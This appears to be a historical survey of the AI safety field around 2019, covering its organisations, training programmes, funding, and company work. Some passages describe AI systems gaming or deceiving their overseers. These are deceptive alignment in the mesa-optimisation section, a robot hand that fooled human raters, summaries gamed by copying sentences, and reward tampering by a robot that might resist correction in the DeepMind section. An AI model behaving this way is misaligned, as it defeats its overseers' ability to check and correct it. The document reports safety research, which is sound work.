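CHAI's robot may learn the wrong preferences. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which MIRI supported, dealt with another possibility, that a system trained on the right goal ends up pursuing a different one. The paper gave the first detailed account of mesa-optimisation.

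"Risks from Learned Optimization" first defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching. Whether a system meets this definition depends on how it works internally, so watching its behaviour isn't enough to tell.

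If a trained system is an optimiser, there are three goals to distinguish: what the programmers want, what the training rewards, and what the system searches for. The "outer alignment" problem is making the reward match what the programmers want, and the "inner alignment" problem is making the system's own goal match the reward.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) gives the example of a program that learns to find its way through mazes. It is rewarded for reaching a door, which is exactly what the programmers want, so the outer alignment is perfect. But every door in training happens to be red, so a program that has learned to look for red things will score the same as one that has learned to look for doors. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, the program that looks for red things will skilfully go to the wrong place, which is a failure of inner alignment.

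A more worrying case is "deceptive alignment", in which the system has learned what the training rewards and does it as a means to some other goal. The programmers could then infer very little from good training results about what the system would do later.

The paper was theoretical, and Hubinger and colleagues did not claim that existing systems had hidden goals of this kind. They thought such goals might arise in more advanced machine learning systems, and that training on more varied tasks would make this more likely. They compared training to evolution, which selected for passing on genes but produced people who sometimes decide not to have children, though they did not expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny. They also assumed that a system which searches will have a coherent goal, and acknowledged that this assumption needed more work. The inner alignment problem might be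 avoidable if programmers could prevent mesa-optimisers from arising.

The paper was also an exception, because by then MIRI kept most of its results private. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explained this policy and described a new research programme on "deconfusion", its term for clearing up basic confusions about how advanced AI would think and act. MIRI expected to make exceptions mainly when releasing a result had a specific benefit for safety.

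MIRI kept its research private unless it decided to release it, and in 2018 it published almost nothing apart from a few pieces such as *Embedded Agency*, a series on its theory of agents. One regular reader had expected secret projects alongside the public ones, and was surprised that the policy covered nearly everything. He knew of a result that MIRI had withheld in 2010 and, as far as he could tell, had never released. Under such a policy, a result can easily stay private long after the reason for withholding it has gone.

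MIRI did not immediately lose much support over its secrecy. Four days after announcing it, MIRI (2018) opened a fundraiser in which 345 donors gave $946,981, well above its first target of $500,000 but short of its second, $1.2 million. In its *2018 in review* (2019), MIRI reported three new research staff and expected to reach six to eight hires by the end of 2019. But at the end of that year, it suggested that its research had gone more slowly than hoped.

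Isolation from other researchers may have harmed MIRI more. In 2019 two academic philosophers criticised functional decision theory, MIRI's account of how an agent should choose. One of them, Wolfgang Schwarz, had refereed MIRI's paper on the theory for a journal that rejected it. He thought MIRI had misrepresented the rival theories, and that its own theory might be a special case of one of them. MIRI pointed out that *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal, had accepted another of its papers on the subject. These disputes concerned published work, but secrecy made any similar mistakes in MIRI's private work harder for outsiders to find.

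### Ought, CSET and the smaller groups

Iterated amplification and debate both rely on the idea that people can answer a very hard question by breaking it into smaller questions, and breaking those up in turn, until they are easy enough to hand out. Ought tried this approach with teams of people, each of whom saw only a small part of the problem.

However, the number of questions grows very quickly. If each question breaks into three and it takes ten rounds to reach easy enough questions, the last round alone produces 59,049. In Ought's experiments, the trees of questions became extremely large. Ought therefore switched from producing answers to evaluating answers supplied by others, which is often much easier. For instance, finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 and 97 do so takes one multiplication.

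Ought also used GPT-2 in place of people for some of the small questions. This work did not settle whether the method could work for every kind of problem. Many researchers suspected that hard thinking requires a grasp of the whole problem or a sudden insight, and that many people working for a few minutes each could not supply either. Disappointing results were still useful, because other researchers were building safety proposals on the same idea.

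CSET had much more money than any of these groups. Its launch grant provided about ten times as much per year as CSER spent. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had led IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. CSET used its research to advise the US government.

AI Impacts and GCRI were tiny by comparison. AI Impacts collected evidence about future progress and found, for example, that AlphaStar's speed and unusual view of the game had helped it a lot. Besides making historical comparisons, GCRI advised people who wanted to work on catastrophic risk. For 2020, it planned to study how to get AGI projects to adopt researchers' safety techniques, a question the technical groups spent little time on.

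### What a university base gave and cost

CSER and MIRI were both trying to reduce existential risk, but from very different positions. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* presents CSER as a way to apply a small part of the university's intellectual resources and reputation to the problem. CSER's researchers regularly met senior civil servants through the university's policy fellowships, and an invitation from Cambridge could bring together officials, company researchers and academics who would not otherwise have met.

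Universities also supplied students. At Cambridge, students ran a reading group on safe AI and founded the parliamentary group. At CHAI, they did much of the research. Shah was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he worked on RLSP, and two of his co-authors worked on it there while affiliated with universities in Amsterdam and Stanford. University researchers found it easier to bring safety into ordinary academic life. In January 2019, CSER's staff helped run a workshop featuring more than 20 safety papers at a major AI conference.

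The main drawbacks of working within a university were delay and paperwork. CSER took three years to make its first hire. By February 2020 it had recruited John Burden, who later wrote the history of the field, for a post that began in July. Universities often require several years of funding before they hire someone. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, for example, had to secure an employee's full funding for multiple years, while a charity could hire from its general funds. University groups turned to BERI for help with hiring largely because of these obstacles.

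Charities did not always grow quickly, because people with the right skills were scarce everywhere. But they could choose one research programme and stay with it, as MIRI did. Academics needed publications and their next grant. CSER's posts had fixed terms of about one to four years, and a researcher on a one-year contract would find it hard to start on a problem that might take a decade.

### What became of them

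FHI closed in April 2024, after 19 years, because of its dependence on Oxford. By the institute's own account, the university's philosophy faculty stopped it from raising money and hiring in 2020, and later decided not to renew the contracts of its remaining staff. The Centre for the Governance of AI avoided a similar closure by leaving Oxford in 2021 to become an independent charity.

Cambridge gave its centres a more secure place within the university. CSER and the Leverhulme Centre are now both part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which also runs master's and doctoral programmes. The institute's *People* lists Rachel Adams as the Leverhulme Centre's executive director.

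CSER has had more trouble keeping a director. According to the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge*, a page for a $1 million grant, the institute's support allowed CSER to fund the post for five years. Matthew Connelly became director in July 2023. Amadae, the co-author of the 2019 work on nuclear weapons, took over in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*.

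CSER's funding has become more permanent. The University of Cambridge's *Spotlight on cultivation* reports that the philanthropist Carl Feinberg gave money to endow a professorship of global risk at the centre, so the post does not depend on new grants. CSER also teaches a master's course in global risk and resilience, and was seeking another assistant professor for it in 2026, according to AcademicJobs' *University of Cambridge Jobs*. The centre still covers a wide range of subjects. In May 2026 the University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'* featured an open course on nuclear weapons that the university had helped to launch.

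CHAI stayed at Berkeley, though Shah left to work on safety at DeepMind. Ought's interest in breaking up questions led it to build Elicit, a research assistant that searches and summarises scientific papers. It made Elicit a separate company in 2023. CSET continued after its first five-year grant ended. Matheny left CSET in 2021 for a post at the White House and later became head of RAND, a large American policy research organisation.

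MIRI changed the most. In early 2024 its leaders announced that they no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time and would put most of their effort into persuading the public and governments to stop the development of more powerful AI. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had announced the secrecy policy in 2018, argued for this in a book for general readers in 2025.

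## How people were trained for the work

In 2019 no standard qualification led to a job at one of these centres or charities. A newcomer typically read about the problem, studied alone or with friends, attended a workshop for a few days, tried a short research project, and then looked for a fellowship, a doctorate or a job. Different organisations ran each stage, usually with a few staff or volunteers, and many people skipped some stages.

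### First contact, self-study and workshops

80,000 Hours published career guides, advised people one-to-one and ran a job board, which listed 35 AI safety positions in September 2019. When it tried to measure its influence for 2015 and 2016, it found 46 people with a relevant quantitative background who said its advice had turned them towards AI safety research. It was counting people's plans rather than jobs they had taken. One reader asked how many of the 46 were undergraduates and how many were professors, which matters because an undergraduate may be years away from doing any research.

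Self-study is cheap, but few people can afford a year without income. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) lists 13 grants totaling $415,697, including $23,000 for one person to spend a year improving their technical skills.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a charity that taught reasoning, ran two kinds of workshop with MIRI. One, AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), began in February 2018 and was open to programmers, mathematicians and physicists, including people with no previous interest in AI safety. Each workshop brought about 15 people to CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, California, for four or five days. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes the content as a mixture of thinking tools and material on AI risk, such as forecasting and different views of where the technical problems lie.

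AIRCS also helped MIRI recruit, since its staff got to know potential employees over several days. In *AIRCS Workshop*, an applicant who did not get a MIRI internship found the application and the workshop too closely linked to describe separately.

The MIRI Summer Fellows Program was longer and more mathematical. Applications for 2019 closed at the end of March, interviews followed in April, and successful applicants received free food and lodging for two weeks in August, according to CFAR and MIRI's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open*. CFAR's *August Newsletter* (2019) reports that 31 people took part. They tried doing their own research, practised writing it up on LessWrong, and heard Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch describe their research plans.

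### Projects, fellowships and doctorates

The AI Safety Camp began when Linda Linsefors went to an effective altruism conference in London in November 2017 to look for people to do research with. She and a few volunteers designed a camp for people who already thought alignment was important and wanted to start working on it. Participants proposed topics, formed small teams and prepared online for six or seven weeks. They then spent ten days together, trying to produce a paper, a long blog post or some code. The camp had no teachers, but teams could write to experienced researchers for advice.

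AI Safety Camp ran its first camp in Gran Canaria in April 2018. The organisers hoped that at least three participants would find funding or a research post within a year, and they reached that target in less than a month. Christiano paid for one team to continue its work. The third camp, in Madrid in spring 2019, is harder to judge. Participants rated it 4.46 out of 5 on average, but AI Safety Camp recorded an experienced researcher's rough verdict that it was "on the edge of fundable". The organisers thought it was probably their least well organised camp.

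Longer programmes had fewer places:

| Programme | Length | Places in 2019 | Cost or support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRCS | 4 or 5 days | About 15 per workshop | — |
| MIRI Summer Fellows | 2 weeks | 31 | Free food and lodging |
| AI Safety Camp, Madrid | 10 days, after online preparation | 28, from 69 applicants | About €750 per participant |
| CEA summer fellowship | One summer | 11 | — |
| FHI Research Scholars Programme | 2 years | 6 to 10 | Salary |
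| FHI doctoral scholarships | A full doctorate | Up to 8 | Full funding |
| Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship | Up to 5 years | 8, from over 175 applicants | About $290,000 per student |

The Center for Human-Compatible AI also took interns for supervised research, including two people who had been to the AI Safety Camp.

FHI started its Research Scholars Programme in 2018 with about six posts for people early in their careers. Scholars had two years to explore large questions about humanity's future, with some training and a good deal of freedom. Good Ventures records that Open Philanthropy gave £1,298,023 to hire later scholars. The programme was not a course in AI safety, and the first scholars to leave the programme went on to different kinds of work. FHI's *Next steps for departing research scholars* lists one who joined CSET in Washington, one who moved to Oxford's new institute for ethics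 in AI, and one who stayed at FHI to help lead its biotechnology research.

Open Philanthropy's fellowship for doctoral students was the most selective. It supported seven students in 2018 and eight in 2019, when fewer than 5% of applicants succeeded. Open Philanthropy looked for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in the long term, but did not require students to work on safety. It was betting that talented machine-learning researchers who took the long-term effects of AI seriously would be useful later, whatever their thesis topic.

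### Who went on to safety jobs

The organisers could find out where some participants had gone, but it was much harder to tell what they would have done without the training. CFAR's August newsletter reported that eight AIRCS alumni had taken new full-time jobs in AI safety, and that about half of them said the workshop had played a substantial part. In December, CFAR (2019) reported 12 alumni in technical safety jobs or internships, three of whom had already left, and credited the workshops with a "non-trivial causal role" in nine of the 12 cases. The December figures look better partly because CFAR included internships and applied a lower standard of influence.

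AIRCS ran six to nine times a year, depending on the account. With 15 people each time, that comes to between 165 and 250 places by the end of 2019. On those figures, about 5% to 7% of participants had gone on to a safety job or internship, and perhaps 4% to 5% had done so partly because of the workshop.

CFAR also counted 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, FHI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the safety teams of DeepMind and OpenAI. Of these, 38 had attended some kind of workshop, and CFAR thought workshops had influenced the careers of at least 15 of them. The attendance figure is evidence of how closely connected the field was, but weak evidence of the effect of training, since people already heading for the field were the most likely to attend. CFAR admitted that neither it nor the participants could predict very well what would have happened without the workshops.

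The most careful evaluation came later, when the AI Safety Camp commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to assess its results. Holton and Yagudin (2024) looked up the careers of 101 people from the 2020 to 2022 camps. The camp's own records show only 91 people joining those camps, so the list may include some who dropped out before the start. Not counting camp projects, 21 of the 101 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp. After excluding those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, Holton and Yagudin were left with eight people, or 8% of the 101, whom the camp had plausibly steered into AI safety.

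Holton and Yagudin also surveyed participants from every camp, but only 24 of about 249 replied. Four of the 24 (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research. If the camps made no difference to anyone who did not reply, that is only 1.6% of all participants. Holton and Yagudin estimated the share of all participants at 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence.

For the cost, they assumed a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year and 100 participants:

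**cost per new researcher = yearly budget ÷ (participants × share who become researchers because of the camp)**

The camp's estimated cost per new researcher is $6,000 to $60,000, with $12,000 to $30,000 as the middle of the range. By comparison, Long-Term Future Fund grants for people building up their skills came to about $53,000 per person per year. With the pessimistic figure of 1.6%, the camp would cost $37,500 to $187,500 per new researcher and compare much less favourably. Supporting the new researcher on grants afterwards costs about another $80,000 a year.

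Two of Arb's directors had been to the camp. One was Gavin Leech, who made the estimate of academic safety research. The evaluation cites him as a typical example of the researchers the camp produced. Holton investigated independently and was surprised by how many people seemed to owe their careers to the camp.

Online courses became a common way into the field after 2019. In 2021, effective altruists in Cambridge ran a seminar on AGI safety for 168 people, with seven weeks of reading and discussion in groups of about five. BlueDot Impact, a charity that trains people for AI safety work, ran a later course. Its report *2022 AI alignment course impact* followed up 342 people who took it. At the start, 18 of them worked on AI safety, and by early 2024, 123 did so more or less full time. BlueDot thought about 20 of the 123 would not have been doing so without the course.

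| Programme | People | Later safety work | Credited to the programme | Share of all participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRCS, 2018–19 | 165–250 | 12 | 9 | 4–5% |
| AI Safety Camp, 2020–22 | 101 | 21 | 8 | 8% |
| BlueDot course, 2022 | 342 | 123 | 20 | 6% |

The shares in the last column are surprisingly close, but they are based on different standards of influence, and each programme either evaluated itself or paid for its evaluation. None of the evaluations compared participants with similar applicants who were rejected. The AI Safety Camp could have done so in 2019, when it turned away at least 29 applicants. But 8% of the 28 people in Madrid is only about two people, so a reliable comparison would have required several years of records from several programmes.

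### Too few supervisors, and no clear route into governance

The biggest gap in the route into the field came after the short programmes. AIRCS, the MIRI fellowship and the AI Safety Camp together had roughly 150 to 200 places in 2019. The longer programmes in the table had at most 37, some of them for people who would work on other subjects. The 80,000 Hours job board listed 35 positions at one point in time, which is not a total for the year, and most newcomers could not have filled a senior post.

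The field had too few people to supervise beginners. With 50 to 140 full-time technical researchers, it could not take on many without slowing its own work. The AI Safety Camp had set out to use experts' time efficiently, yet many senior researchers were slow to answer its emails. Advisers might reply too late if the organisers waited until the teams had chosen their topics, but writing earlier might mean approaching people with the wrong expertise.

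Participants noticed the problem too. In 2021 they gave the camp's mentoring and feedback an average of 3.58 out of 5. The score rose to 4.11 in 2022, when mentors chose the topics.

The people who ran the programmes were also overstretched. Most organisers of the first AI Safety Camp were too exhausted to lead another one soon. Thirteen long-term employees had left CFAR by the end of 2019, and five of them gave burnout as a substantial reason.

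A further difficulty for governance was the lack of a clear route into the work. A future alignment researcher could at least take a doctorate in machine learning, but a governance researcher might need some law, economics, international relations and computer science, which universities usually teach in separate departments. In his 2017 post for AI Impacts, Farquhar suggested filling this gap with a master's or doctoral course in AI strategy and policy at an existing university.

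The University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme* provided part of what Farquhar wanted. It offered doctoral students in subjects from computer science to international relations funding and office space at the institute, but it was not a course in governance. The Centre for the Governance of AI was still a small place to train, with seven core researchers and 16 affiliates in 2019, the year its first doctoral student graduated.

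In 2020 FHI took over CEA's summer fellowship. It had planned six to twelve places in Oxford, but ran the programme remotely and took more than twice as many fellows as CEA had in 2019. FHI received about 300 applications and interviewed about 50 people. Thirteen of the fellows worked on AI governance and only three on technical AI safety.

### What employers said they needed

In June 2018, 80,000 Hours asked leaders of effective altruist organisations which kinds of people they lacked. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) gives the answers of 37 people, about two-thirds of those invited. They included staff of MIRI, FHI, Open Philanthropy, DeepMind and OpenAI, but also people who worked on animal welfare and global poverty. Each could choose up to six kinds of talent that their own organisation would need over the next five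 years, and up to six that the whole movement would need:

| Kind of talent | Own organisation | Whole movement |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 20 | 21 |
| Management | 20 | 17 |
| Generalist research | 19 | 14 |
| Machine learning and AI | 11 | 19 |
| Government and policy | 7 | 23 |
| Philosophy | 2 | 0 |

Leaders ranked government and policy expertise first for the movement but well down the list for their own organisations. Most thought someone should employ policy experts, but few expected to do so themselves. 80,000 Hours could not tell whether the leaders wanted these people to work in government, at existing outside policy organisations or at new ones, which made it hard for anyone considering a career in AI governance to know what to train for. CSET, which opened the following year, was one of the first large employers to make this clearer.

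The leaders were much less worried about a lack of enthusiasm. They thought the main difficulty was turning moderately involved people into full-time workers, and the next was helping those workers achieve more. Only seven wanted their own organisations to have more people who were extremely enthusiastic about existential risk, and nobody chose this as a need of the whole movement.

### Whether money or people were scarcer

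In the same survey, the leaders rated how much a lack of talent and a lack of funding held their organisations back, on a scale from 0 to 4. Talent averaged 2.8 and funding 1.5, up from 2.6 and 1.1 the year before. Both shortages seemed to be getting worse, and the gap between them had narrowed slightly.

80,000 Hours asked how much money would make up for losing a typical recent employee for three years. The median answer was $450,000 for a junior employee and $3 million for a senior one. Nine of the 27 people who answered about a senior employee named $10 million or more.

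A charity could value a junior employee at $450,000 and still have few vacancies, because the valuation was for someone it had already found, checked and partly trained. A new applicant takes up the time of senior staff, who were themselves in short supply. The leaders were also thinking of extra donations, not money from their existing budgets, and many answered quickly, perhaps influenced by the previous year's results. 80,000 Hours had little confidence in the figures. In April 2019 it warned that its use of "talent gaps" had caused confusion, and said it was more useful to name the particular skills a problem needed.

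Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours had argued since 2015 that money for effective altruism was growing faster than the number of people who could use it. He called the difference a "funding overhang". Between 2017 and 2019 he thought that people might be catching up, because no new donor as large as Good Ventures had appeared. By 2021 he thought the overhang was larger than ever, and he illustrated it with partly invented numbers. He assumed that donors could spend 2% of their wealth each year indefinitely, and that 30% of the movement's members needed jobs costing $100,000 a year:

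| | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Donors' wealth | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Members | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Sustainable yearly spending | $200 million | $1,000 million |
| Yearly cost of the jobs | $75 million | $225 million |
| Overhang | $125 million | $775 million |

The table compares wealth with people, but applicants in 2019 depended on how much donors were actually giving. Open Philanthropy had deliberately kept its grants at about the same level since 2017 while it evaluated its progress and built up its staff. A new project could therefore go unfunded even though the movement had plenty of money. Todd's own list of scarce skills supports this, since it included evaluating grants, running large projects and thinking of good ways to spend a lot of money.

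Both sides of the dispute were therefore partly right about 2019. Established organisations wanted experienced people more than money, while beginners and the volunteers who trained them often lacked money. The first AI Safety Camp cost only €11,572, but its income came from two charities and two sets of private donors.

The balance also changed quickly. In 2021 Todd warned that FTX, which made up about $18 billion of the wealth he counted, might easily lose 80% of its value. After FTX collapsed in 2022, AI Safety Camp did not pay the stipends it had promised for its Prague retreat. Without the $18 billion, Todd's overhang for 2021 would still have been about $415 million a year, more than three times the 2015 figure. Even so, in early 2024 AI Safety Camp, which then had 130 participants, announced that it might have to close. It needed another $21,000 to run a minimal camp the following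 year.

### The programmes of 2025 and 2026

The AI Safety Camp still runs and is now much larger. In 2025, 418 people applied to join its teams. The camp invited 173 of them and 156 joined, more than five times as many as in Madrid. It has been mostly online since 2020 and lasts about three months. It relies less on outside experts because, since 2023, each team has had a research lead who proposes the project and helps choose its members. In 2025 the camp accepted 31 of 51 applicants for that role. Using research leads makes better use of scarce senior researchers, but some teams now learn from people who are fairly new to the field.

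On the funding site Manifund, the organisers asked for enough to pay each research lead $1,500 and each team member $1,000 for three months of part-time or full-time work at the next camp. Many participants therefore still need another income.

The route into AI governance work is clearer than it was in 2019. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2024* offered people new to the subject three months of independent research with a mentor, and the programme continued in 2026. Selection for the 2026 fellowship began with a written application and an automated assessment, followed by a paid test and an interview. Most of the older programmes have ended. MIRI had stopped planning AIRCS workshops by 2023, and FHI, which ran the Research Scholars Programme, closed in 2024.

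Newcomers still compete for a limited number of jobs. AI safety adds about 280 technical and non-technical positions a year, at the growth rates fitted to the 2025 headcount. The AI Safety Camp alone trained more than half that many people in 2025, and many of the positions go to people with experience. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, based on interviews with participants, argues that more organisations should try to hire the talented people the camp finds.

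Little is known about how many of the newest trainees will find safety work, and most of the evidence on earlier groups comes from the programmes themselves or from surveys. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, by utilistrutil, draws on a survey of 72 former participants in MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go* compiles career data on more than 600 fellowship alumni. It does not establish how many are still in AI safety one, two or three years later, or what proportion would have entered the field without a fellowship.

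## What AI companies did, and whether large firms stayed out

Some of the safety jobs that newcomers wanted in 2019 were at companies trying to build AGI. The two main ones were OpenAI in San Francisco and DeepMind in London, which Google had bought in 2014. Both had safety teams, so the claim that large firms had stayed out can only mean that few companies did safety work and that those companies did little of it.

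### OpenAI's charter, its investors and its safety team

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a charity, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman among its founders. In its charter, published in April 2018, it promised to do the research needed to make AGI safe. It also made the unusual promise to stop competing with another project and help it instead, if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. This would typically apply if the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. The weak point was that OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival qualified.

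OpenAI soon decided that it would need billions of dollars, mostly for computing, and that donors would not give that much. In March 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" company under the charity's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the charity would get the rest. In July, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, 33 times what Open Philanthropy had awarded OpenAI two years earlier, and became its preferred partner for selling the technology. Because Microsoft expected a return, the deal made it harder for OpenAI to keep its promise to stop competing.

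OpenAI had about 100 staff in March 2019, divided among capabilities, safety and policy. Its safety team worked mainly on how to train systems whose behaviour people could not easily specify or check. One method was learning from human preferences, which OpenAI and DeepMind had published in 2017. A person watches two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the better one. A program learns to predict these choices, and the robot trains on the predictions. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. But a robot hand that was meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

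In September 2019 the team tried the method on GPT-2. Teaching the model to continue a text in a cheerful style took 5,000 comparisons. Summarising articles took 60,000, and the model mostly copied whole sentences, which was an easy way to satisfy raters who were checking for mistakes. In one run, a coding error reversed the reward. The raters had given their lowest marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that while the researchers slept.

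Human judges approved both the hovering hand and the copied sentences. Debate was meant to reduce this problem by having two copies of a system argue for different answers while a person decides which one won. The hope is that a judge who could not find a flaw alone will recognise it when the opponent points it out. OpenAI's first test, in 2018, used pictures of handwritten digits and a simple program as the judge, which saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The test favoured the honest debater because neither side could lie about a pixel.

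Because real judges would be people with biases, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell of OpenAI argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that safety teams should hire people who knew how to study such judges. One donor who reviewed the year's research agreed, but thought they had tied the case too closely to debate, since a better understanding of human judgement would help with other methods too.

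Iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano worked on at OpenAI, repeats two steps. First, a person answers a hard question with help from several copies of the current system, which answer the smaller questions it breaks down into. Then the researchers train a new system to give the same answers directly, and that system helps with the next, harder questions. Mistakes can build up over the rounds. If each round kept 98% of the quality of the one before, about two-thirds of the original quality would be left after 20 rounds.

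### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 was the best-known case of a company holding back an AI model because of possible harm. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. OpenAI was worried that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so in February 2019 it published only a version one-twelfth as large. It released bigger ones over the next nine months while it and several outside groups looked for signs of misuse. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate how credible the text from the larger versions was:

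| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | — |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Judging by these ratings, the versions released by August already posed most of the risk from convincing fake text, and withholding the last version for three more months did little to reduce it.

Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was grandstanding. Others complained that they could not check or build on the withheld model. One outsider planned to publish his own version until researchers at OpenAI and MIRI persuaded him not to. OpenAI's caution delayed a determined imitator by about six months. In August, two graduate students at Brown University published their own version, which they said had taken about $50,000 of cloud computing.

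In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. One would expect this if the staged release had worked, but also if the model had never been very dangerous. A better defence of the staged release is that OpenAI was practising for models that would be dangerous, and starting a discussion about when to publish. The discussion had little effect at first. The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) reports that 32 of the 70 AGI projects active in 2017 published some of their code, as did 33 of the 72 active in 2020.

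### DeepMind and Google Brain

According to AI Impacts, DeepMind probably had the second-largest technical safety group at the end of 2016, with the equivalent of three or four full-time staff, behind MIRI, which had seven research fellows. No company had publicly committed to expanding its safety team.

In 2019 DeepMind researchers worked on reward tampering, in which a system raises its score by changing how the score is calculated. Suppose a robot earns a point for every diamond it collects, and can reach a switch that makes rocks count too. If there are far more rocks than diamonds, a robot that plans for the highest future score will go to the switch first.

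Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter analysed such cases with causal influence diagrams, which use separate symbols for the robot's decisions, facts about the world and the reward, and arrows to show what affects what. If a path runs from a decision through the scoring rule to the reward, the robot may gain by altering the rule. One solution is for the robot to judge every plan by its present rule. A heap of rocks is worth nothing under that rule, so the robot has no reason to touch the switch. However, it may have a reason to stop people from correcting a bad rule, because a correction counts as a loss under the present rule. The donor found many of the proposed solutions familiar, but thought the diagrams made it easier to compare ideas from different research groups.

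Another DeepMind group looked for rare disasters by studying earlier, weaker versions of the same system, which fail more often and so are easier to learn from. This method can't find failures that begin only when the system becomes more capable, which were the ones that most worried people about AGI.

Google Brain, a separate research team within Google, had the equivalent of only about one person working full-time on safety at that time. Its staff worked much more on adversarial examples and on visualising what an image classifier has learned. That work is safety research in the broad sense, but little of it was aimed at AGI.

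### How many AGI projects worked on safety

The claim that large firms had stayed out rests on three premises:

1. Few of the companies working towards AGI had staff working on its safety.
2. Where there were such staff, they were far outnumbered by people making AI more capable.
3. Competition rewards companies for speed, so they had little reason to change this.

The best evidence on what AI companies did is a pair of surveys by GCRI, the small research group that Gordon Irlam funded. In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), GCRI's co-founder Seth Baum tried to list every active AGI project in the world. He searched 11 earlier technical surveys, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings, two online lists and the web. He found 45 projects in 30 countries, and most of the projects were doing nothing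 visible about safety.

For the 2020 update, Fitzgerald and colleagues also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They found 72 projects that had shown some public sign of life since the start of 2018. They also found 25 that Baum had missed in 2017, so they could compare the two years using the same search. They called a project active on safety if it had dedicated efforts, moderate if it only acknowledged the problem, and dismissive if it thought the worry mistaken:

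| Position on safety | Found in 2017 | Active in 2017, wider search | Active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Moderate | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Unknown | 26 | 39 | 38 |
| Total | 45 | 70 | 72 |

With the wider search, the active share rose only from 23% to 25% in three years, although spending on AI safety was growing quickly. The true share may be higher, because Fitzgerald and colleagues relied on public statements and found no stated position for more than half of the projects.

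But many of the inactive projects were probably too small to have safety staff. Thirty of the 72 had about five full-time people or fewer, and some were one person's hobby. Only four had around 50 or more: OpenAI, DeepMind and two academic projects to model the brain. The first premise is therefore true of AGI projects in general but false of the largest companies, which probably mattered more. Companies were also not obviously worse than universities. Of the 42 projects based only in companies, 19 were active or moderate on safety, compared with five of the 13 based only in universities.

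The surveys also leave out much of the AI industry. Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded deep learning teams unless they declared that they were trying to build AGI, because these teams would have far outnumbered the others on the list. The 72 projects do not include Google Brain or any unit of Amazon or IBM. The exclusion was a sensible way to keep the survey manageable, but it left out teams that could bring AGI closer without stating it as their aim.

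### What the other large technology firms did

OpenAI and DeepMind did not publish the sizes of their safety teams in 2019, but CFAR counted 66 technical alignment researchers at five institutions, including these two. Even if half of the 66 worked at the two companies, those 33 people would have been a minority of the staff at either one, since OpenAI had about 100 staff and DeepMind had several hundred.

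The other large firms did a good deal of work that the wider use of "AI safety" covers, and several also had a unit in the 2020 survey:

| Firm | Work on fairness, security or principles by 2019 | AGI project in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Six principles for AI and an internal ethics committee | Microsoft Research AI |
| Facebook | A tool for finding bias in its models; $7.5 million for an ethics institute in Munich | CommAI |
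| Amazon | Up to $10 million for fairness research, matched by the US National Science Foundation | None |
| IBM | Free software for detecting bias and for testing models with adversarial inputs | None |
| Baidu | Ethical principles that put safety and human control first | Baidu Research |
| Tencent | Its own principles; a security lab that misled a Tesla's steering with stickers on the road | Tencent AI Lab |

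These firms were involved in fairness and security. Amazon's contribution alone, which was to be spread over three years, was more than the five best-known safety groups spent in 2019. But none of this work was about a system that might escape human control. Microsoft came closest by investing in OpenAI, though most of that money was for making AI more capable. Facebook's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, argued publicly in 2019 that people were wrong to expect intelligent machines to want power.

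Principles were also easy to announce. Google published its own in 2018 after employees protested against a military contract. In March 2019 it appointed an outside council to advise on ethics, but dissolved it within ten days because of protests about its members. Funding research did not guarantee that a firm would accept critical findings. In January 2019, outside researchers reported that Amazon's face-analysis software mistook darker-skinned women for men 31% of the time, and Amazon disputed their methods.

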